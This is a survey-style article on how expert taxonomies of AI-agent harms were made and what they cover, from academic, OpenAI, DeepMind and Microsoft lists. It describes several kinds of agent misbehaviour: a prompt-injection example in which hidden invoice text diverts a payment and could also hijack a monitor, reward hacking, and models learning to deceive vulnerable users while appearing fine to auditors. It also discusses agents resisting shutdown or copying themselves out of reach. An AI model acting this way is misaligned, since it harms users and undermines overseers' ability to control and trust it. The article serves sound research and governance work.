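# Expert lists of harms from AI agents: who wrote them, how they were made, and what they cover

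## What an expert list of agent harms is

An AI agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with limited human supervision. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent told to arrange a trip to Leeds looks up trains, compares prices, buys a ticket and enters the times in a calendar. No agreed line separates agents from other software. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree, and so does *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues.

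An expert list of agent harms is a list of the harms AI agents might cause, written by people qualified by their knowledge of the subject. They reason about what could happen, whereas people who compile incident databases count what has already happened. Companies use these lists in practice. For example, Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommends the company's own list to engineers designing an agent and to security staff who want to know how to attack one before launch.

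### Failure, harm and category

Suppose the owner of a small joinery firm lets an AI assistant read the firm's email and pay its bills. An invoice arrives that appears to come from the timber supplier. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the bank details on file. The assistant replaces them and sends £2,400 to a stranger. Security engineers call it prompt injection when an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads.

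A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, here the assistant's tendency to follow instructions that did not come from its user. Harm is damage to a person, group, organisation or society, here the missing £2,400 and perhaps a supplier who stops delivering. Either can happen without the other. If the bank holds the payment as suspicious, the assistant has failed but nobody has lost anything. If the assistant pays every bill correctly for a year, the firm might then let its part-time bookkeeper go. If thousands of firms do the same, the result is a systemic harm, meaning one that spreads through society from many actions, even if none is serious alone.

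A typology is a list sorted into categories by a stated principle, and that principle determines which category the stolen payment falls into. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the Microsoft whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, sorts failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are unique to agents or already familiar from other generative AI. It classes prompt injection as an "existing" security failure. Shavit and colleagues instead distinguish between a failure, when the agent does its job badly, a vulnerability, when an attacker can take it over, and an abuse, when somebody uses it for harmful ends. The joiner's loss comes from a vulnerability. It would have been a failure if the assistant had misread the amount on a genuine invoice, and an abuse if the joiner had used the assistant to send out fake invoices.

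The choice affects what a reader notices. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) observe in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* that failure-based taxonomies help people examine a particular technology but often give little help in anticipating who or what gets hurt. A security engineer working through a list of failures will find the hidden text in the invoice, but the effect on the bookkeeper's job is much harder to find that way because it didn't come from a failure.

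### Why experts wrote the lists before there was much to observe

People usually learn about a product's dangers by recording accidents and looking for patterns. At the start of 2023 there was little to record about AI agents. Chan and colleagues noted that systems able to make decisions in open-ended settings, over long periods and without human intervention, had not yet been widely deployed to the public. A year later, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) dated the earliest advanced assistants to the second half of 2023 and found relatively few studies or precedents on their future role in people's lives.

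Waiting makes a technology harder to change, a problem David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a young technology but lack the information to predict its effects well, because those appear only with extensive development and wide use. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched, and people have less power over it because changes are slow and expensive. In the joiner's case, a company building its first payment assistant can decide in an afternoon that the software must ask before paying a new account, but it does not yet know whether that safeguard matters more than twenty others. Once a million firms have arranged their bookkeeping around automatic payment, everyone knows how money is being lost, but adding the safeguard disrupts all those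 firms.

Gabriel and colleagues cite Collingridge in arguing that anyone who waits for certainty will probably intervene too late. They propose ethical foresight, which means reasoning about the moral problems of a technology before it exists or is widely used. Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that deployment was likely to go ahead whether or not anyone had studied the consequences, because companies and armed forces had strong reasons to build more agentic systems and faced few regulatory obstacles.

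Foresight does not remove the dilemma, because guesses made early, when they are easiest to act on, can miss some harms and include others that never occur. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their work may overlook risks that only later development will make evident. For agents, the period of near-total ignorance was short. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the company's April 2025 list as "largely forward-looking" and adds seven categories after a year of testing.

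### Ways of producing a list

Making an expert list of agent harms means identifying the harms, sorting them and, less often, ranking them by severity. A procedure that does one of these well may not do the others at all. Older industries already have procedures for these tasks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews ten techniques from fields including finance, aviation and nuclear power, and concludes that they will not suffice for catastrophic risks from AI but that companies have no excuse for skipping them. The people who made agent lists borrowed some methods from elsewhere and improvised the rest. All of these methods are called elicitation, which covers any procedure for getting judgments out of experts, from informal comments on a draft to anonymous rating in rounds.

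The easiest method is for authors to reason from the literature. They combine published research with their own view of how the new system differs from older ones, and produce a set of categories with an argument for each. A harm that nobody has written about is included only if the authors happen to think of it. Workshops gather a wider range of harms. People from several disciplines meet to discuss a question about the future, and someone must then sort their many overlapping suggestions.

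Many authors also send a draft to invited readers, then accept or ignore their corrections. Shavit and colleagues thank their commenters by name, which some authors don't do, but the acknowledgements don't show what each commenter objected to. Readers also tend to respond to the headings already in the draft, so this method is probably better for correcting a list than for finding what it lacks.

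Interviews draw on the experience and worries of people who build or run the systems, and they turn up specific problems. Microsoft, for example, interviewed outside practitioners who were developing agents. Such people know their own products in detail, but they have less reason to know what happens to someone who never uses the product, such as the bookkeeper.

Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, starts from a description of a system. The analyst asks how each part can fail and with what effect, then lists the failures and their consequences in a table. Bryan and colleagues used the method on existing and expected agents. They tried to make systems fail, and reviewed code and threat models (structured accounts of who might attack a system and how). They list effects such as "user harm" separately from the failures that lead to them.

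A drafting committee turns wording proposed by its members into a text they can all accept. This agreement gives the text standing, but the text may leave out anything contentious. Joint work of roughly this sort predates agents. In 2020, Microsoft worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations to codify attacks on machine-learning systems. A Delphi study is a survey in rounds that produces group ratings on a set of questions. Experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own.

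*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, ranks risks without generating any. Over three Delphi rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for probability, severity and several other criteria. The risks came from *The AI risk repository* (2024), by Peter Slattery and colleagues, a taxonomy that itself sorted existing risks. Saeri and colleagues report that it brought together 74 frameworks, and that most of the 1,725 risks in them fitted into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues took their first set of headings from a taxonomy of language-model risks that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022.

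The headings that the experts rated in late 2025 come partly from a list that researchers at one company, DeepMind, wrote for an earlier kind of system. The DeepMind group left aside longer-term worries about far more capable AI, but the risk with the joint highest severity score in the Delphi study was AI "possessing dangerous capabilities", so the repository evidently includes a good deal that the DeepMind list did not. The ratings still depend to a lesser extent on the inherited headings, because experts can rate a listed risk low or high, but a harm without its own entry receives no score.

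### Two taxonomies the agent lists inherited

The DeepMind list exists in two versions. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues worked on the first, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. Language models are the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. All 23 authors gave DeepMind as an affiliation, and three also gave a university. They collected possible risks from civil society organisations, news reports, and research in AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender studies, linguistics and studies of technology in society, then added more from their own experience. This version lists 21 risks in six areas.

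The conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), has the same 23 authors but describes the method differently. In this account, researchers at DeepMind first held interdisciplinary "horizon-scanning" workshops and discussions to identify risks, including ones that had not yet appeared. They then reviewed the literature in depth to understand the risks better and check for gaps. Both accounts may be accurate, since a project of that length can easily alternate between reading and discussion. But neither separates the risks first found in published research from those first raised in a company meeting, and that distinction matters for understanding how the method shaped the content.

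In the 2022 wording, the six areas are:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion;
- information hazards, such as leaking private data or inferring it correctly;
- misinformation harms;
- malicious uses;
- human-computer interaction harms, such as trusting a human-sounding program too far;
- environmental and socioeconomic harms.

Weidinger and colleagues also labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", a simple but useful way to show readers which harms had already been recorded and which were predicted.

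They excluded harms from training the models, such as the working conditions of people who label data, and risks specific to particular applications other than general conversational agents. Most of the remaining harms occur when a person reads what the model has written and believes bad medical advice, takes offence, or runs malicious code. The joiner's assistant can do harm without a reader because it moves the money itself, and a taxonomy of what can go wrong with text has no obvious category for that.

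Shelby and colleagues, a team from Google, McGill University and the Australian National University, relied on existing work as much as possible. They carried out a scoping review, which maps what a field has already written. In February 2022 they began searching a computing literature database with eight terms, including "algorithmic harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm". The search found 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. They added 125 more by following up citations and searching the output of non-governmental and professional bodies, then discarded 38, leaving 172.

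Two researchers then read every text independently and noted each description of harm, creating a new code whenever they met a new kind. The team merged codes that meant the same thing ("physical harm" and "physical injury", for example) and clustered the rest. Where one term in a cluster dominated by frequency of citation and was broad enough to cover the others, it became the heading. They went through the clustering three times and ended with five types:

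- **Representational harms:** a system reinforces demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a social group.
- **Allocative harms:** it withholds jobs, housing, credit or other resources from groups that are already disadvantaged.
- **Quality-of-service harms:** it works worse for some people because of who they are.
- **Interpersonal harms:** it damages relations between people or communities.
- **Social system harms:** it increases inequality or destabilises society at large.

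This procedure is far better documented than DeepMind's, and another team could repeat much of it. But it is partly circular, because "allocative harm" and "representational harm" were search terms before they were results. Shelby and colleagues justify this by the dominance of both ideas in the field since 2017. Naming categories by citation count also favours whatever academics already discuss most. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the review concentrated on academic outlets, largely missed the work of community advocates, and covered literature with a mainly Eurocentric outlook. They also acknowledge that a taxonomy can hinder the imagination of the practitioners it is meant to help. The theft of the joiner's £2,400, for example, fits this one poorly. It would presumably count as "economic loss", but that is a subtype of allocative harm, a category built around unfairness between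 social groups, and the joiner's social group played no part in the theft.

Chan and colleagues cited both taxonomies in their February 2023 paper on agentic systems, which Shalaleh Rismani, second author of the sociotechnical taxonomy, co-wrote. The main lists since then are these, together with the Delphi ranking, which covers AI in general.

| Date | Authors | What they listed | How they made it |
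|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Chan and colleagues, mostly at universities | Harms from increasingly agentic systems | Argument from earlier research |
| December 2023 | Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI | Safety practices and indirect social impacts | Authors' draft, with comments from invited readers |
| April 2024 | Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and Google Research | Ethical and social risks of AI assistants | Ethical foresight by groups of specialists, with outside feedback |
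| April 2025 | Bryan and colleagues, Microsoft | Failure modes of agents | Testing, interviews and failure analysis |
| June 2026 | Microsoft | The same list with seven new categories | A further year of testing |
| June 2026 | Saeri and colleagues, with 272 experts | Ratings of 24 AI risks | Three-round Delphi study |

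## The 2023 academic typology argued from earlier research

Chan and colleagues wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* for the 2023 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They name four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination, and argue from published research that systems with more of these characteristics will cause certain harms.

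### Four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues illustrate growing agency with the example of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types queries, opens papers, looks through their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The comparison applies to all four characteristics, though the paper doesn't go through them one at a time.

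| Characteristic | Definition | Search engine | System that writes the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it | The user chooses every query and decides which papers matter | The user gives a topic |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in | Nothing happens to a search result until the user opens it | The system opens papers, follows references and writes the text itself |
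| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if its designers built or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective | It ranks pages for one query, whatever the user wants them for | It works towards a finished review, perhaps one that readers would score highly |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead | It can treat each query separately | What it reads first affects what it looks for next and what it finally writes |

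The example is weakest on directness of impact, because a bad literature review harms nobody until somebody relies on it.

A system can also work alone for long periods without being very agentic. Engineers call many factory robots autonomous because they work this way, but the robots follow strict limits and affect only the product in front of them. Chan and colleagues mean something closer to delegation. They borrow from principal-agent theory, an economic account of what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) without dictating how to do it, and the two have different information and incentives. Here people are the principal and the software is the agent.

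Other researchers have since used the four characteristics to decide which products count as agents. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, applied them to systems available in 2024 and listed 67, leaving out products that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. Because the characteristics are matters of degree, the index needed a cut-off, and the one it used depended heavily on judgement. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, drew partly on the 2023 characteristics but added firmer tests. For example, a system had to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and to use other software at least three times on its own initiative.

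### How the authors made the list

Chan and colleagues report no survey, workshop or coding procedure, and they don't explain how they searched the literature or which harms they considered and dropped. Three of the 22 authors made major contributions to the project's direction and eleven to the writing, including two who did both. Chan and colleagues also thank eleven other people by name for comments.

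In most of the argument, the authors take a harm that researchers have already documented in ordinary algorithms, ask what would happen if the system needed fewer instructions or less supervision, and conclude that the harm would probably grow. For example, earlier work had found that algorithms concentrate power among the people who design and run them. A more agentic system can take over more tasks, so it would probably concentrate more power.

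An argument from earlier research can show that a harm is plausible and connect it to harms that people already understand. It can't show that the list of harms is complete. It also can't show how often a harm will happen or how serious it will be, and the authors don't estimate either.

Some of the research they relied on was their own. They cite three papers for the claim that recommender systems have an incentive to manipulate people, and two of the group, Micah Carroll and David Krueger, were each first author of one. Part of their argument about political authority draws on work by Seth Lazar, whom they thank for comments. The paper and its sources are therefore not fully independent, though this is no reason to reject the claims, since people usually write about what they know.

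Chan and colleagues address researchers in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and present each harm as an extension of a topic those researchers already studied, such as long-term fairness, unaccountable decisions or the power of technology companies. This framing probably made the subject easier to accept for readers who were busy with the harms of existing systems. It also favoured harms to society over losses to a single user. The theft of the joiner's £2,400 does not clearly fit the 2023 list, because the damage is immediate, falls on one firm and does not change who holds power.

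### Systemic and delayed harms

Chan and colleagues pair systemic harms with delayed harms, which appear only some time after their cause. Both are easy to miss and hard to repair.

Their clearest example is YieldStar, software from the company RealPage that suggests rents for empty flats each day, partly from private data on what nearby competitors charge. The American news organisation ProPublica investigated it in 2022. In one Seattle neighbourhood, ten firms managed 70% of the flats, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings. But ProPublica found it hard to separate the software's effect on rising rents from that of a housing shortage.

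Economists have since tried to measure it. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) compared American apartment buildings with and without pricing software from 2005 to 2019. Rents were lower in buildings with the software during the 2008–2010 recession and higher during the recovery, so part of the effect was faster adjustment to the market. But a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profits fitted the rents better than one in which each landlord maximises its own. Calder-Wang and Kim put the difference at $25 a month for each of about 4.2 million homes. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives a higher figure, $70 a month.

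None of this proves that landlords colluded. Calder-Wang and Kim make no legal finding, and in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are still working out how to distinguish collusion from the ordinary effects of better information. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data to set current rents. The court approved it the following May, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

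The rent case therefore supports the claim that many small automated decisions can add up to a large harm. But it is a poor example of agency, because managers could reject the suggested rents, even though they accepted as many as 90% of them, according to former RealPage employees who spoke to ProPublica. Managers still made the final decision, so directness of impact was low. Systemic harm evidently doesn't require much agency, but the case can't show how much worse the harm would be if the software also signed the leases.

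Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, fit the argument better. When Chan and colleagues were writing, Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed versions that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error which actions raise a score. If the score is the time people spend on the platform, the system can raise it by showing people what they like or by changing what they like. A system that plans over months has more opportunity to change people's preferences. Chan and colleagues note that there is evidence on both sides about social media's effects on mental health, polarisation and fake news.

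Carroll later tested the incentive on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so an auditor who checked a few dozen conversations at random could easily have found nothing wrong.

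Evidence from real users is less direct. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm moved their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not produce a comparable shift back. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, and their declared party allegiance did not change. The effect outlasted its cause, as the idea of delayed harm requires, whether or not a shift to the right counts as harm. But the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm gained anything from changing people's politics, and the shift may have been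 a by-product of showing them whatever held their attention.

Courts have begun to deal with harm to individual users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a woman $6 million in a trial over social media addiction (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Both companies disagree with the verdict.

### Collective disempowerment

Chan and colleagues use the term "collective self-governance" for a community deciding together how to run its affairs, whether that community is a village or all of humanity. They describe two ways agents could weaken it.

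In one, people lose power altogether. A town council could vote to let a system set its tax rates. It could also lose control without a vote, if one department automated its budget and another its planning decisions, each for good reasons, until the councillors were approving proposals they could not have worked out themselves. No single department might see a risk large enough to worry about. Chan and colleagues insist that people would still have chosen this outcome, even if through many separate decisions.

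Taking power back could be difficult. Designers struggle to specify the right objective, and even a system trained on the right one may behave differently in new surroundings. The system would also have to balance the interests of many people who disagree. Understanding one decision may not help people much in understanding a long plan. For instance, staff might be able to explain why a family did not get a tax discount, but not the ten-year strategy that led to the refusal. This matters for democracy because, as Lazar argues, people's consent to an authority carries little moral weight if they can't find out why it decides as it does.

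Each step of the argument is believable, but the authors give no example of a community that has lost power in this way. They explain how it could happen without anyone intending it more convincingly than they show that it is likely.

In the other form, power goes to a few people. *The Society of Algorithms* (2021), by Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade, describes a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who control the algorithms behind much of modern life. Chan and colleagues give two reasons why agents would strengthen this elite. Companies already produced most large-scale results in machine learning, and training larger models on more data is a fairly dependable way to make systems more agentic. Agents could also do work that older software could not, such as running a business or deciding national economic policy, which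 would increase the power of whoever controls them.

Later evidence supports the first reason. Nearly all of the 30 leading agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), all made by large American companies. Their index can't show whether those companies have used their strong market position to gain political power.

The two forms could occur together, although they seem to conflict because a company that fully controls an agent has not lost power to it. For example, a company might own the council's tax system and profit from all its decisions without being able to explain them.

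### Harms yet to be identified

The last category covers harms that nobody has yet found. Chan and colleagues expect some to come from emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody deliberately built into the system. They discuss two examples, reward hacking and instrumental goals.

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not foresee and may not want. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score left the course and went round in circles, collecting points without finishing. More capable systems can be more prone to reward hacking because they are better at finding such loopholes, and the authors cite research in which it increased abruptly with larger models or longer training. They also worry about reward hacking in finance, health care and law, where a company might knowingly deploy a dangerous system if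 the harm would fall on other people.

An instrumental goal is a goal that helps with achieving another. Some instrumental goals, such as acquiring money, help with almost any other goal, so systems with very different tasks might all pursue them. There was little evidence of this in 2023. Ethan Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or to persuade its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues warn against overstating this finding, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

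Both examples are failure modes that researchers already knew about, so neither is really an unidentified harm. Only who would get hurt, and how, is unknown. The heading is still useful because it shows readers that the list is unfinished and gives them some idea of where to look for more harms. It also supports precautions that don't depend on knowing the harm in advance, such as keeping highly agentic systems out of certain sectors. But it can't replace a longer list, because evaluators can't test for an unnamed harm and no later event could prove the category wrong.

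### Objections and forecasts

Chan and colleagues expected some readers to object to the word "agency", because a company that describes its software as an agent may find it easier to blame the software. They reply that agency and responsibility are separate, and compare the developer to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They chose the word to counter the view that developers fully control how their systems behave.

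The reply is sound but limited. An employee normally has one employer, whereas an agent may have a developer, a deployer (the company that runs it for customers) and a user, and the comparison doesn't help to decide which of them is liable. Staufer and colleagues are still uneasy about the wording. They say in a note to their index that they use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand, and that such terms may make AI systems seem misleadingly human.

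Chan and colleagues also considered the objection that their paper was premature. People had been too optimistic about AI since the 1960s, language models were still poor at planning, and AI products failed so often that buyers might refuse more agentic ones. They accepted that these problems were real, but argued that progress didn't depend on a breakthrough, because performance improved predictably as developers trained larger models with more computing power and data. They also thought hype and investment would overcome any reluctance to deploy unreliable products.

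Events have proved them right, and they were too cautious about technical progress. They said they were not predicting that systems much more agentic than those already in development would arrive soon. By 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues, agents had gone well beyond compiling literature reviews and had begun to write papers that passed academic peer review. Deployment grew quickly too. About half of the 67 systems that Casper and colleagues indexed first appeared in the second half of 2024, and 24 of the 30 in the later index came out or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. These counts probably exaggerate the acceleration, because both indexes leave out many older products. But Staufer and colleagues also cite a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

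The prediction that developers would ignore known problems under pressure to deploy is harder to check. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations specific to agents. A company can test a product without publishing the results, so these figures are a more reliable measure of what developers disclose than of whether they ignored known problems.

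The most serious objection concerns techno-determinism, the belief that technology develops inevitably and determines society's direction. If agents are inevitable, nobody seems accountable for building them and regulation looks pointless. Critics also say this belief overlooks the social causes of harm. Chan and colleagues reply that a person can campaign to ban some uses of agents while studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails.

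The complaint about social causes is largely wrong. The authors base their forecast mainly on social causes, including commercial and military incentives, the lack of regulation, and researchers' wish for prestige. They also propose measures that would make no sense if the outcome were fixed, including limiting computing power and barring systems above a set level of agency from fields such as energy, finance or criminal justice.

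The worry about inevitability is stronger, because work on coping with agents can make their arrival look settled. Chan and colleagues do little to counter this beyond framing their claims carefully. Still, people can accept their warnings without accepting that the technology is inevitable. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a position paper that builds on their work, concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits at the highest levels of autonomy.

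### How the list changed within a year

Chan returned to the subject with a mostly different team. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, reduce the four characteristics to a single definition of agency: the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to do so. They say outright that their list of risks is not exhaustive. It has five headings:

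- malicious use;
- overreliance and disempowerment;
- delayed and diffuse impacts;
- multi-agent risks, such as feedback loops between automated trading programs;
- sub-agents, meaning further agents that an agent creates to do part of its work.

Systemic and delayed harms remain almost unchanged under the third heading. The new example is an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the final hiring decision and then analyses how the recruits perform. Any bias could become entrenched long before anyone noticed, and the worst effects might show up only across many companies. Disempowerment now results from overreliance, as people come to depend on agents because human lawyers, for example, have become slow and expensive by comparison. Reward hacking, instrumental goals and harms yet to be identified no longer have their own headings.

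The paper's purpose explains much of the change. Chan, Ezell and colleagues wanted to know what information people need about agents in use, and assessed three ways to get it: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what the agent did. They therefore chose risks that people could track with this information. They included attacks as one reason an agent that people rely on might malfunction, so the theft from the joiner would now fit under overreliance.

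## OpenAI's 2023 practice paper

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023), by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, is mostly about seven safeguards. Ten months earlier, Chan and colleagues had started from harms and mentioned precautions along the way. The OpenAI paper lists harms directly only in a short section near the end, which covers harms that spread through society. Readers have to infer the other harms from the safeguards. For example, the advice that users should always be able to switch an agent off implies that an agent might do damage its user wants to stop.

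### Agency as ability

Shavit and colleagues use the word "agenticness" for how far a system can adapt as it pursues complex goals in complex surroundings with little direct supervision. It has four components:

- goal complexity, or how hard the goals would be for a person and how wide a range of them the system can achieve (a program that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts text into the two subjects);
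- environmental complexity, or how complicated the surroundings are in which it can succeed (a program that plays every board game expertly has more than a chess program);
- adaptability, or how well it copes with the unexpected (human customer-service staff have more than an automated system with fixed rules);
- independent execution, or how far it can reliably achieve its goals without human help (a car that drives itself in certain conditions has more than an ordinary car).

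They cite Chan and colleagues, but the two definitions measure different things. Two of the 2023 academic characteristics, underspecification and directness of impact, describe how little people control the system, while OpenAI's four components are all abilities. The joiner's assistant from the first section pays bills without asking, so its impact is very direct. But one hidden sentence in an invoice can mislead it, so it would score poorly on adaptability and independent execution. By OpenAI's definition, a clumsy system with access to a bank account is not very agentic, although it may be more dangerous than a competent one.

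The definition also makes agency sound desirable. Shavit and colleagues describe the benefits of agency before they discuss safeguards. They call agenticness an "impact multiplier" because the effects people expect from AI will probably come sooner and be stronger as systems become more agentic. They don't say whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Later papers have adopted the definition, including *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), which covers authorship, inventorship and legal liability.

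### A plane ticket to Japan

Three parties have the most influence over what an agent does. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds a product around it, writing its standing instructions, connecting it to other software and designing what the customer sees. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. Companies can share a role or have more than one. If a small firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and servers, OpenAI is the developer, OpenAI and the firm are both deployers, and the customer who uses the assistant to arrange a meeting is the user.

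Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval, and the user could have refused to let unreliable software spend money. Even the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the purchase. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a recorded talk for OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) told the story with a California roll and a $2,000 ticket, and left out the airline.

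Since everyone could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others, and perhaps nobody will fix the problem. The blame might also fall on someone who could not reasonably have done anything. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or legal entity, other than the AI system itself, to be accountable for every "uncompensated direct harm" an agent causes. They propose that society agree in advance on what each party should do, so that after an accident people could check who had failed to do it. If deployers were supposed to ask before every purchase and this deployer didn't, it would be the obvious party to pay for the ticket.

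A case against Air Canada shows why they ruled out blaming the software. The airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the passenger sued when the airline refused a refund. Shavit recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible, and lost.

The paper's focus on accountability affects which harms it covers and where. The unwanted plane ticket and the joiner's stolen £2,400 fit that focus easily, because each involves a victim, a sum of money and several parties who could have acted differently. The bookkeeper's loss of a job because the assistant works well is harder to fit in, since every party may have followed every practice. Shavit and colleagues put harms of this kind in a separate section, which doesn't hold any particular party responsible for them.

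The same focus leads them to consider strangers who deal with somebody else's agent, victims whom engineers could easily miss. If the agent cheats a stranger, it matters a great deal whether anyone can find out who was running it.

### Seven practices and the harms they presuppose

Most of the harms in the table below come from examples that Shavit and colleagues give in passing. They leave some of the responsibilities open. The middle column also draws on what Shavit said in the talk.

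| Practice | Who would mainly carry it out | Harm it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate whether the agent suits the task | Deployer or user | The agent fails at work it was never reliable enough to do, or helps someone with propaganda or cyberattacks |
| Limit its actions and require approval | Deployer | The agent makes a large, irreversible mistake, such as a wrong payment |
| Set its default behaviour | Developer, sometimes deployer | The agent guesses wrongly what the user wants and spends money or causes disruption |
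| Make its activity legible | Deployer | The agent pursues the wrong goal and nobody notices in time |
| Monitor it automatically | Deployer or user | The agent makes mistakes faster than people can read its records |
| Make it traceable to a person | Deployer | A criminal uses an agent to cheat someone who can't find out whose it was |
| Keep it interruptible | Deployer and user, with the data centre as a last resort | The agent goes on doing damage because nobody can or will stop it |

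Agents are difficult to evaluate because they take many steps, and small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. One early OpenAI customer, building an agent to fix problems on Amazon's cloud service, tested the agent's information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. But an agent can pass every such test and still fail to put the steps together. Shavit and colleagues see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

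Approval works only if people pay attention, and a user who has to approve a hundred actions in an afternoon will probably stop reading them. A capable agent could also get round a ban by emailing someone else and persuading them to take the forbidden action. Default behaviour would help in cases that nobody thought to ban. An agent that assumes "users prefer if I don't spend their money" would at least have paused before buying the plane ticket.

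Legibility means that users can see what an agent did and why. Language models can make this easier by writing out their reasoning step by step, but early research had shown that they don't always rely on the reasoning they write. They may also produce thousands of words for each action. A second AI system could read these records instead of the user, but it might double the running costs if it used the same model, and it might be vulnerable to the same attacks. If the joiner's deployer had added a monitor, the white text in the invoice could have taken over both the monitor and the assistant, and nobody would have received a warning.

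To make agents traceable, Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent an identifier linked to its user, similar to a business registration. A bank or shop could ask for it before a risky transaction. Criminals would have good reason to fake one, and an identifier does not help people who never interact with the agent, such as the victims of a hacker who used the agent to prepare an attack.

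Shavit and colleagues discuss the gravest harms under the heading of interruptibility. They begin with an agent whose user switches it off after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, so it needs a way to notify the two guests. An agent may also have started other agents, which have to stop too. They then consider agents that resist being switched off, agents that copy themselves to computers beyond their user's reach, and agents that society depends on so heavily that stopping them would be too disruptive, as it would be with the banking system.

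Starting from safeguards has the clear advantage of revealing harms the safeguards themselves might cause. Monitoring records can expose private information, people who know they are being watched may censor themselves, and an authoritarian government could use the records to control people. Anyone with the power to shut down dangerous agents could also use it against harmless ones. A conventional list of what agents might do would probably leave out these harms, because agents don't cause them.

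### Four indirect impacts

Shavit and colleagues use "indirect impacts" to mean effects that result from many agents and from society's reaction to them. They list four that society will probably have to address actively, and they expect others that nobody has foreseen.

The first is adoption races. Suppose an agent writes software very quickly but occasionally leaves a serious security flaw. A company that believes its competitor is using the agent without supervision may do the same for fear of losing customers. Every company's software then becomes easier to attack, even if all of them would have preferred to go more slowly. Companies under this pressure can easily ignore the flaws because they are rare. A product that failed every day would put buyers off.

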